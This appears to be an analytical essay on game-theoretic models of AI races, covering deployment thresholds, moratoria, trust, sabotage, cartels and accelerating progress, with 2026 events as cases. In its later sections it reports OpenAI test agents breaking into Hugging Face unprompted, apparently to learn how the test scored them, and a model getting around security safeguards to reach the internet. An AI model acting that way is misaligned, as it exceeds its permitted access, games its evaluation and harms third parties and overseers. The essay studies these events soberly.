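| 0 | 10 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 100 | −10 | −20 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 1,000 | −190 | −200 | 12.5 | 262.5 |

Deploying first is always 10 points better than letting the rival deploy first. A worse catastrophe doesn't change the first threshold but raises the second, so the suicide region grows.

In the model, the chance that AGI is safe is π = 1 − e^(−λ*τ*), where *τ* is the time spent on safety research and λ is the speed of learning. If λ is 0.5 a year, *V* stays at 25 and either player could deploy at any time, each would deploy after about one year, when AGI has a 40 percent chance of being safe. If a catastrophe brings a loss of 100, deployment isn't worthwhile until after about four years, when that chance is 88 percent. With a loss of 1,000, deployment isn't worthwhile for more than eight years, but each player would still deploy after about one year.

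Tan suggests two remedies. In the first, a developer would deposit money before deploying and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Unlike the catastrophe, this penalty falls only on the leader, so it doesn't cancel out. In Tan's formula, the leader loses the deposit with probability 1 − π. The deposit must be twice the cost of the catastrophe to make the leader wait until deployment benefits the two players combined. Tan accepts that nobody could pay this for a global disaster, but a smaller deposit would still raise the threshold for deploying. With a catastrophe cost of 100, a deposit of 50 would double the threshold from 12.5 to 25.

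The second remedy is to share AGI's value. In the same example, the leader waits long enough if the follower gets 40 percent. With an equal split, nobody has a reason to race, however cheap deployment is. But this remedy faces the commitment problem, since a winner with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to share, and its rival would know that in advance.

### Why the nuclear threshold is different

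Tan contrasts this race with a nuclear standoff. A state considering a first strike has a probability π of destroying its enemy's weapons before they can be used. If the strike fails, retaliation costs it *D*. If it doesn't strike, nothing happens and it gets 0. Striking is therefore worthwhile only when

*V* > [*I* + (1 − π)*D*]/π,

where *V* is now the value of disarming the enemy. This threshold rises with the cost of nuclear war. With the numbers above, it is 37.5 when war costs 100 and 262.5 when war costs 1,000. If the strike had only a 10 percent chance of success, the threshold would be 1,000 even at the lower cost, and for this reason a well-protected nuclear force is a strong deterrent.

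When the follower gets no share of AGI, the nuclear threshold has the same formula as the *V* a leader needs to come out ahead. The two cases differ only in what happens to a player that waits. In the nuclear case it avoids the war because its enemy also waits, but in the AGI case its rival deploys, so it faces the same risk of catastrophe as if it had deployed first.

Tan justifies the difference by pointing out that a nuclear-armed state can threaten retaliation, while nobody could retaliate against the owner of a safe AGI. That is a good reason to think rivals are harder to deter in the AGI race, but it doesn't follow that they are certain to deploy, because they might hold back to avoid a catastrophe that would hurt them too. On the other hand, a state that was sure its nuclear-armed enemy was about to strike couldn't avoid war by waiting either, as in Schelling's problem of reciprocal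 fear.

### When would a state pause out of self-interest?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. The chance of catastrophe is 15 percent if the winner raced, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers, and zero if the winner paused. In the equations, a state that pauses can still win, so a pause amounts to slower work with full precautions rather than a permanent stop.

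A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − *W* and a catastrophe −*C*. The winner's advantage, *W*, is 1 if the loser gets nothing. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead and on σ, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. Let *r* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice, *s* the safety level of a racing state (0.85), and *B* = (1 − *s*)/σ the strength of the boost from racing. If the rival pauses, a state prefers to pause when

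*C* ≥ *Wr*(1 − e⁻ᴮ)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

If the rival races, it prefers to pause only when

*C* ≥ *sWr*(eᴮ − 1)/(1 − *s*) − 1.

Each formula applies to both the leader and the laggard, which gives four thresholds in all. The table works them out for several cases.

| State | Pauses if its rival pauses and *C* is at least | Pauses if its rival races and *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rivals (*W* = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
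| Equal rivals, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Equal rivals, smaller prize (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Leader with an 88 percent chance of winning | 0 | 1.4 |
| Laggard with a 12 percent chance of winning | 3.6 | 16.4 |

The last two rows use the same *W* and σ as the first. The equal rivals in the first row both race if *C* is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the game is a stag hunt, in which each state pauses only if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. If one state has a clear lead and *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because cutting corners gives it the best chance of winning.

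More uncertainty about how to build superintelligence makes a pause easier, because racing then does less to improve a state's chances. A smaller prize also helps. Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can serve a state's own interests, and that it may be closer than critics assume because concern about losing control of AI is growing. As evidence of this concern, they cite expert statements, polls and the government AI safety institutes founded since 2023. None of these measures *C*, and the polls are of Americans, so they are weak evidence of how the Chinese government sees the risk.

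Whether a moratorium could hold also depends on how dangerous a race is. If racing carried a 5 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 15 percent, equal rivals would need a *C* of 2.9 rather than 1.6 before a mutual pause could hold.

### Racing as a problem of trust

Katzke and Futerman start from assumptions much like Tan's but reach a more hopeful conclusion. For the sake of argument, they accept two claims made by supporters of an American race to superintelligence: that the first state to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their own survival first. They argue that if both claims are true, a state that races has to survive three dangers in turn.

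A state that races to build superintelligence risks war, because its rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence. It could race without much risk of war only if its rivals didn't understand superintelligence, didn't know about the project, or thought they could win. The first condition contradicts the assumption that states are well informed, and a project of that size is unlikely to stay secret. Rivals would think they could win only if the race were very close, which would leave no time for caution. Espionage adds to the difficulty, because rivals may catch up by stealing the state's work, or attack if they can't steal it.

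Another risk is that developers lose control of the AI. A superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage only if it outclasses every other country's AI as well as their armies. This suggests that AI would be improving extremely fast, leaving developers very little time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system might be able to overpower their own country's courts, legislature and army, so an American victory could destroy the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

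Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer that neither raced, and would race only out of fear that the other will. Their example gives each state 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, the payoffs are 2 and 0, and the game is a trust dilemma only if the racing state gets the 2. In that case, a state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *t* expects 10*t* from holding back and 2*t* + (1 − *t*) from racing. It should hold back if *t* is at least one ninth (about 11 percent). This fits their claim that verification could be enough even if it is far from perfect.

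In another of their examples, holding back requires much more trust. The United States thinks that a superintelligence it built would have a 10 percent chance of escaping its control. It also thinks that if it doesn't build one, there is a 20 percent chance that China will, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would too.

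The difference comes from what happens to a state that races alone. With the first set of payoffs, racing alone is almost as bad as a race between both states, whereas in the second example it goes well nine times out of ten. The first set is realistic only if war and the concentration of power add a lot to the 10 percent risk. If they raised the total risk of racing to 50 percent, the United States would need to be only 50 percent sure that China would not race. But leaders who expect to control the superintelligence may not see the concentration of power as a danger.

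Verification doesn't change these payoffs, but it can give each state more reason to trust the other. Coe and Vaynman found that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman, who cite this research, expect superintelligence to be an easier case for arms control than AI in general, because a project would need huge data centers that satellites can see, and no economy would depend on it yet. They acknowledge that this would change if developers could train such a system across many smaller sites or with much less computing power.

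### Does waiting lower the risk?

The models differ mainly in how one player's restraint affects the risk. In Tan's model, waiting doesn't change the risk a player faces, because its rival deploys. For equal rivals in the model by Roussel and colleagues (with σ = 0.1), the risk is 15 percent if both race and zero if both pause. If only one pauses, that state still has an 18 percent chance of winning safely, so the risk falls to about 12 percent. Because of that small reduction, a state will pause alone if it considers the catastrophe bad enough.

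In the game by Abraham and colleagues, whether the risk of catastrophe restrains a state depends on what its rival does. If the rival accelerates, both states bear the loss from catastrophe whatever the first state does, so the loss doesn't affect that state's choice, as in Tan's model. If the rival keeps to the baseline, the state can avoid the loss by doing the same, so a large enough loss deters it from accelerating. According to Tan, Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, while Tan models a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate.

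To test how much depends on this, suppose a player in Tan's model thinks its rival will deploy with probability *q* if it waits, and that otherwise nobody deploys and both get 0. With no share for the follower, it deploys only when

*V* > [*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*]/π.

| Chance that the rival deploys anyway | *V* needed to deploy if a catastrophe costs 100 | *V* needed if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
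| 100% | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 90% | 15 | 37.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 137.5 |
| 0% | 37.5 | 262.5 |

The top row is Tan's result and the bottom row is the nuclear standoff. The size of the loss from a catastrophe matters in every row except the top one. When AGI is worth 25 and the loss is 100, a player should wait if it thinks there is more than a 50 percent chance that its rival will wait too. When the loss is 1,000, a 5 percent chance is enough. So the suicide region is a stag hunt once the players can expect each other to wait. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger, as Tan found, but players also need less trust to escape it.

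Two things make this less reassuring. First, Tan describes the follower as losing its sovereignty, but gives it a payoff of 0, the same as if nobody deployed safe AGI. If being dominated were instead a loss of 50, the confidence the follower needs in its rival would rise from 50 to 83 percent when a catastrophe is a loss of 100, and from 5 to 21 percent when it is a loss of 1,000. Second, trust must last for as long as AGI is dangerous. If a rival has a 10 percent chance of deploying each year, the chance that it will have deployed passes 50 percent after seven years.

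This also affects two of Tan's other conclusions. Tan expects that a limited AI disaster would not slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. That holds if each side remains certain the other will deploy, but a disaster that frightened both governments could make each more willing to believe the other would wait. Tan also thinks inspections would calm the race while both sides were far from AGI. Near the end, inspections could have the opposite effect, because a laggard that learned its rival was about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first. In terms of the table, good inspections lower *q* in the early years and may raise it in the last months.

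The moratorium model can be tested by making the opposite change. Suppose a race by either state brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe no matter who wins. For equal rivals, a mutual pause can still hold as long as *C* is at least 1.3, so a moratorium can still be in each state's own interest. But pausing alone no longer lowers the risk, so a state whose rival races will always race too, even if *C* is a million. The claim that a bad enough catastrophe makes a state pause on its own therefore no longer holds.

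Waiting can raise the risk if the rival is less careful. When a player thinks its own AGI is safer than its rival's, Tan adds a "saviour premium" of *D*(π_self − π_rival) to the gain from deploying first, where *D* is the loss from a catastrophe and π is the chance that a player's AGI is safe. Suppose the player puts that chance at 80 percent for its own AGI and 70 percent for its rival's. With a loss of 100 from a catastrophe, the premium is 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy AGI that was worth almost nothing to it. Because the premium grows with *D*, such a player races harder the more it fears a catastrophe. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

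By the same formula, a larger catastrophe makes the player less willing to deploy if it thinks its rival is more careful, even if the rival is sure to deploy. If the player thinks its rival's AGI has a 90 percent chance of being safe, the *V* it needs before it will deploy rises to 25 when the loss from a catastrophe is 100 and to 137.5 when the loss is 1,000. Both rivals can believe they are the more careful one, though at least one must be wrong. Sharing safety research and test results might therefore slow the race, while appeals to fear would only speed it up.

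### Sabotage as a third choice

Neither Tan's model nor the moratorium model lets a player stop its rival by force, which would be another way to lower the risk without deploying. Suppose AGI adds 25 to a player's payoff and a catastrophe subtracts 100. The player's expected payoff is −10 if it deploys first and −20 if its rival does. Attempting sabotage subtracts 2 and has a 70 percent chance of ending the rival's project for good. The expected payoff from sabotage is then 0.3 × (−20) − 2 = −8, so sabotage is the player's best choice if it is sure that the rival would otherwise deploy.

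With this option, the size of the catastrophe matters again, even to players who don't trust each other at all. If the loss from catastrophe is below about 86, a player would rather deploy first. Above that, it would rather attack. When the loss is 1,000, for example, it expects −62 from sabotage and −190 from deployment. The rival can make the same calculation, so a greater shared danger could turn a race to deploy into mutual sabotage, the result of Root's first game. Both players would do better if neither deployed nor attacked, which would give each a payoff of 0. But a player loses only 2 by sabotaging unnecessarily, compared with 20 by waiting while its rival deploys. If the loss from catastrophe is 100, a player would therefore hold back only if it thought its rival was at least about 86 percent likely to do the same.

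## What does competition between AI developers contain that the models leave out?

In the last example, a developer lost only 2 points for sabotaging a rival. It wasn't sued, and it kept its customers and suppliers. Most models of the AI race also assume that a developer chooses all its own moves, that it faces one rival or several identical ones, and that the rounds never speed up. Events in 2026 cast doubt on each of these assumptions. Better models could address some of the problems, but others depend on numbers that nobody knows.

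### Rivals that share courts and customers

Cursor is a program for writing software with AI models from several companies. In August 2026, SpaceX, which also owns Elon Musk's AI developer, xAI, acquired Cursor. OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, dated August 28, that it would stop supplying models to Cursor. It proposed a cutoff on November 12 and said Cursor would get no new models before then.

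OpenAI gave past cheating as its reason for ending its partnership with Cursor. It said that Twitter had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. In a repeated game, the cancellation would be punishment for earlier defections, but it was far milder than the punishments in the models. OpenAI used a clause that let it cancel after a change of ownership, and it gave 76 days' notice, the most the contract allowed. Cursor's chief executive said OpenAI's models made up only about 5 percent of its traffic, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Ends Cursor Partnership Over SpaceX Buyout*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) noted that users could still reach those models for some tasks by paying OpenAI directly.

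The cutoff never happened. On November 12, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. On December 2, the two companies announced a new agreement that keeps OpenAI's models in the product, now called Grok Build, and adds newer ones. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the deal also includes stronger protections on how SpaceX can use the models and their output.

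A player using grim trigger would never have made that deal. Punishments that end can still work, though. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, both sides go back to cooperating after *n* rounds of hostility. A cheat gains 4 points and then loses 4 in each of those rounds, so cooperation requires

δ + δ² + … + δⁿ ≥ 1.

One round of hostility is never enough to deter defection. Two rounds are enough if the discount factor δ is at least 0.62, and three if it is at least 0.54, which is close to the 0.5 needed when hostility is permanent. Rivals can therefore resume cooperation fairly quickly, as long as the punishment hurts while it lasts, and losing 5 percent of Cursor's traffic might not have hurt SpaceX much.

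OpenAI hasn't explained why it changed its mind. Clubic reports guesses by the news site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX wanted to protect a product that had cost it $60 billion. SpaceX may also hope to rent computing power to OpenAI, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. If so, these companies are each other's suppliers and customers as well as rivals, and one that cripples another may lose a large source of income.

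Courts matter more than lost business for more serious hostile moves. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, an expected fine of 4 points is enough to stop A from defecting against a cooperative B. But if A's attack disables B for good, A gains 4 points in every round, so the expected fine must be at least 40 points at δ = 0.9 and 400 at δ = 0.99. A company can't pay more than it owns, so to deter such an attack, a court would have to impose something lasting, such as making the attacker give up its gains.

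Economists could easily add fines, trade and temporary punishments to existing models, and the new models would probably describe competition between companies in one country quite well. But economists don't know whether a court would act in time against a company whose lead was growing every week. The existing, harsher models still apply to competition between states.

### Promises that rivals match

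In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). As a first step, Anthropic would give independent evaluators the same access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine models during training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

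Matching promises count as reciprocity in a repeated game only if each side's restraint depends on the other's, so that each would stop holding back if the other did. Anthropic committed itself without waiting for anyone else. Altman reportedly called the evaluators a good idea, which is a reason to have them even if Anthropic doesn't.

Amodei has described another way for good practices to spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. If evaluators lower a company's payoff by 1 point but raise it by 2 through recruitment and public trust, the company will accept them whatever its rivals do. The two explanations predict different behavior only if one company breaks its promise. A company that was reciprocating would then withdraw its own evaluators,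 while one competing for staff would keep and advertise them.

Companies can match each other's speed as easily as each other's caution. The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic can set an example only by staying near the front, which encourages others to race as well.

Evaluators could still make later cooperation easier. Amodei expects voluntary standards to work better with permanent evaluators who can verify them, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports. Suppose A can hide its cheating for *m* rounds, earning 10 points in each, before B finds out and retaliates forever. Cooperation then holds only if

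δ*ᵐ* ≥ 0.5.

At δ = 0.9, the agreement survives only if *m*, the number of rounds cheating can stay hidden, is no more than six. Having evaluators inside the company should reduce *m*.

With completely reliable evaluators, two companies could cooperate even in a game played only once. Each would sign a pledge to hold back if, and only if, the other had signed the same pledge. A company that signs gets 6 if its rival signs too and 2 if it doesn't, while a company that refuses gets 2 either way, so signing can't leave a company worse off. This works only if neither company can secretly break the pledge, which would be hard for a few outside evaluators to ensure in a company with thousands of employees.

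So far, the steps that slow a developer down more have not been conditional either. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that in November Anthropic delayed its next model's pre-training, the stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, until at least January. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) adds that smaller research projects continued, which will make up for some of the lost time. In September, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet.

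According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI says its pause hurt it competitively, and it wants common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't fall behind. Amodei now argues that only a law can ensure widespread compliance. Both positions suggest that the companies don't expect reciprocity alone to support much restraint.

Game theorists can easily model conditional promises, but they don't know how each company would react if the other broke its word. The company itself may not know until that happens.

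### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August, that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them.

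The models discussed so far assume that players always know what they have done themselves, even if they are unsure what their rivals have done. But an AI developer may not know what its own agents have done. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack on Hugging Face took place from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face announced it on July 16. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20. If Hugging Face had asked on July 17 whether OpenAI was behind the attack, OpenAI would have given a wrong answer even if it had answered honestly.

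American officials can investigate a case like this. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* also reported that Alabama had opened an investigation of OpenAI after 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company about the attack. If the victim had been a Chinese laboratory, the Chinese government would have had to decide whether to believe that the attack was an accident, since a state that had ordered it would also have called it an accident. Outside investigators such as METR make an innocent explanation easier to believe, and embedded evaluators could too, if a foreign government trusted them.

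Schelling's players could attack by mistake, and a repeated game can also include accidents. Suppose each round has a 10 percent chance of an accident that looks exactly like an attack, and δ is 0.9, leaving aside the damage accidents do. If both sides respond to any incident with permanent hostility, neither wants to attack on purpose, because the lowest δ at which restraint holds rises only from 0.50 to 0.56. But an accident still ends the peace after ten rounds on average.

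The two sides can make peace last longer by forgiving some incidents, but one of them may then attack deliberately and call it an accident.

| Chance that they forgive an incident | Average number of rounds until hostility begins | Value of keeping the peace | Value of one disguised attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 41 | 28 |
| 80% | 50 | 54 | 52 |
| 90% | 100 | 57 | 58 |

In this example, a developer can safely forgive four incidents in five, but forgiving nine in ten makes it worthwhile for a rival to disguise an attack as an accident. A model can therefore show how forgiving to be only if someone supplies the accident rate, and nobody has a good estimate of that rate for AI agents. The rate also depends on how carefully each developer tests its systems, so a developer that skimps on safety testing may start a conflict with a rival it never meant to harm.

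### Punishments that can be turned up or down

In a prisoner's dilemma, each state can only cooperate or defect. This leaves out the partial responses available to real governments, which can tighten trade restrictions a little after a broken agreement and relax them later.

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will never agree to slow down if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States should use the threat of throttling China's AI development to secure a deal that binds both countries. Limiting China's access to advanced chips is an obvious way to throttle that development.

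A mild punishment can deter cheating if it lasts long enough. Suppose China would make a one-time gain of 4 points by breaking a deal. At δ = 0.9, a restriction that reduced its payoff by 0.45 points a round forever would deter it, and so would one that reduced its payoff by 1.3 points a round for four rounds. Threats of such restrictions are also easier to believe than threats of missile strikes.

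The harder problem is to convince China that the restrictions will end. Suppose racing freely is worth 40 to China, a deal that leaves it behind is worth 30, and throttling takes away 15. Without the threat, China refuses the deal. With it, racing is worth only 25, but China must also consider the chance *q* that the United States will keep throttling after the deal. It then accepts only if

30 − 15*q* ≥ 25,

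so *q* can be at most one third. Suppose the United States offers more equal terms, worth 38. China would still refuse without the threat, but with it would accept unless *q* was above 87 percent. Better terms can therefore make up for a lack of trust.

The United States would have a reason to keep throttling, because every month without chips sets China further back. Unlike a fine, throttling increases the American lead as well as punishing China, so the Chinese government could see it as preparation for domination and respond as the declining side does in Powell's model. In Stafford and Trager's model, the laggard accepts second place because the leader keeps sharing knowledge with it. A similar offer to China would fail if Goldstein and Salib are right that China would reject any permanent second place.

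It is also unclear how much throttling would hurt. Two US House committees say in a report that Chinese models are spreading among American companies because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. Cursor built one of its models on a Chinese one, and later told the committees it might phase out Chinese models, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. The US Commerce Department has announced a rule to limit Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips, which is one way around a ban on buying them.

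*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. This could mean that each should hold back if the other does, as in a stag hunt, or that each should hold back whatever the other does, in which case they would hardly need an agreement. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, when rivals are equal, a catastrophe has to be several times worse to justify pausing alone than to justify pausing together.

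Graded punishments are easy to add to a model, but it is much harder to find out how much the US and Chinese governments value coming first, and each has reason to exaggerate its willingness to race.

### Bystanders, cartels and governments

When OpenAI announced that it was leaving Cursor, Anthropic promised more computing power for its own models there. A bystander could gain much more if its rivals sabotaged each other. Suppose developers A, B and C each have a strength of 10, and a developer's chance of winning the race equals its share of the total. If A gives up 2 of its own strength to destroy 5 of B's, and B then does the same to A, both fall to 3 and C's chance of winning rises from about 33% to 62.5%.

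| | A's chance | B's chance | C's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sabotage | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| After A sabotages B | 34.8% | 21.7% | 43.5% |
| After B retaliates | 18.8% | 18.8% | 62.5% |

A's attack lowers B's chance of winning by nearly 12 percentage points, but C gains about 10 of them without doing anything. Without C, the same attack would raise A's chance from 50 to about 62 percent. If the attack used up 3 units of A's strength instead of 2, it would still help A in a two-way race but hurt A in a three-way one. In the models of Armstrong and Han, extra developers increase the pressure to cut corners on safety, but here an extra developer makes sabotage between equals less attractive.

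Having several rivals can also weaken the threat meant to stop a leader's bid for dominance, because each rival may leave the sabotage to someone else. Suppose each rival gains 20 if the leader is stopped, and a rival that commits sabotage loses 5 and always succeeds. A single rival would certainly act. If the rivals decide separately and all behave alike, the chance that none of them acts is about 6 percent with two rivals, 12.5 percent with three and 18 percent with five. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

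Companies and governments also play at the same time, and a move that is cooperative among companies can look hostile between states. Amodei asked American companies to slow down, but he also supported chip restrictions on China so that it couldn't overtake the United States. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed his proposal. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected it, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI.

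In a chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. They argue that ordinary arms control doesn't suit AI because civilian and military systems are often identical, which would make inspections especially intrusive. The cartel would instead enforce standards that make military AI easy to tell apart from civilian AI, such as watermarks, separate hardware or special safety protocols. Companies would join because governments might pay more for approved systems and help with the cost of compliance, and because companies that stayed out could lose access to valuable markets.

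A cartel could also help with the problem of a victim that can't retaliate, since the other members could punish the attacker. But cartels are hard to hold together. Suppose *n* companies share government orders equally. A company that secretly ignores the standards can undercut the others and win every order for one round, after which they expel it and it gets nothing. Cheating doesn't pay as long as

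δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

This threshold is 0.5 with two members, 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten. A smaller cartel is therefore more stable, but it leaves out more developers, who can ignore its standards.

Companies can't simply form such a group themselves. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Competition law exists largely to stop rivals from agreeing to compete less, so the courts that discourage companies from sabotaging each other may also prevent them from cooperating. Vaynman and Volpe's cartel could avoid this problem because governments belong to it, but those governments would have to want the cartel.

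More complicated models can include all these players, but they will probably still not predict much, because each additional player adds possible coalitions and equilibria. The folk theorem already allows many outcomes with two players, and with a dozen companies and governments it would be hard to predict which agreement they would reach, if any.

### When the rounds get shorter

Amodei wanted to slow down because AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, partly because AI systems now help build their successors. If AI speeds up AI research, each round of progress takes less time than the last, but people still need just as long for inspections, court cases and negotiations.

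Suppose each round of progress has a 10 percent chance of giving someone a decisive lead, so that δ is 0.9 even for a developer that values the future as much as the present. By the earlier formula, an agreement survives if cheating can stay hidden for up to six rounds. If a round takes two months, inspectors have a year to discover the cheating. If AI then makes research four times faster, they have only three months, and an inspection system that was fast enough at first could become too slow.

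Anthropic has begun experimenting with a limit on speed. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable. To see what such a rule could do, suppose one generation of models takes 60 days to build and each later generation takes half as long as the one before.

| Generation | Days needed without the wait | Days needed with the wait |
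|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 74 |
| Second | 30 | 44 |
| Third | 15 | 29 |
| Fourth | 7.5 | 21.5 |

The wait adds less than a quarter to the time needed for the first generation but nearly triples the time needed for the fourth. With the wait, a company could complete at most 26 generations in a year, however fast research became. Without it, the formula would allow any number of generations within 120 days, which is impossible in practice because chips and experiments would also limit progress.

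But if the company waits alone, it finishes its fourth generation 56 days after a rival that doesn't wait, and by then the rival may be far ahead. The temptation to skip the wait therefore grows as AI speeds up, which is also when the wait matters most. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announces these measures alongside proposed principles for legislation that could impose similar limits on every American developer.

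Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different limit in November. They want society to restrict how far AI can surpass human intelligence and to require new safeguards before a system crosses each threshold. This would slow a race at the points where it seemed most dangerous, but only if developers and governments could agree on how to measure superhuman intelligence.

Stochastic games can represent progress that speeds up and payoffs that change, but a modeller still has to specify how large a lead lets a developer dominate the others, if any lead does. Suppose this threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 6 to 36 months of progress at today's speed. A six-month lead today would then not be decisive. If research becomes four times faster, a six-month lead represents 24 months of today's progress, and the chance that it is decisive rises to 60 percent. A rival that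 had felt safe could then fear for its survival, even though it is still six months behind.

The range from 6 to 36 months is invented, and no experiment could safely find the true figure. Two governments with the same intelligence about each other's AI could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether they still had time to negotiate.
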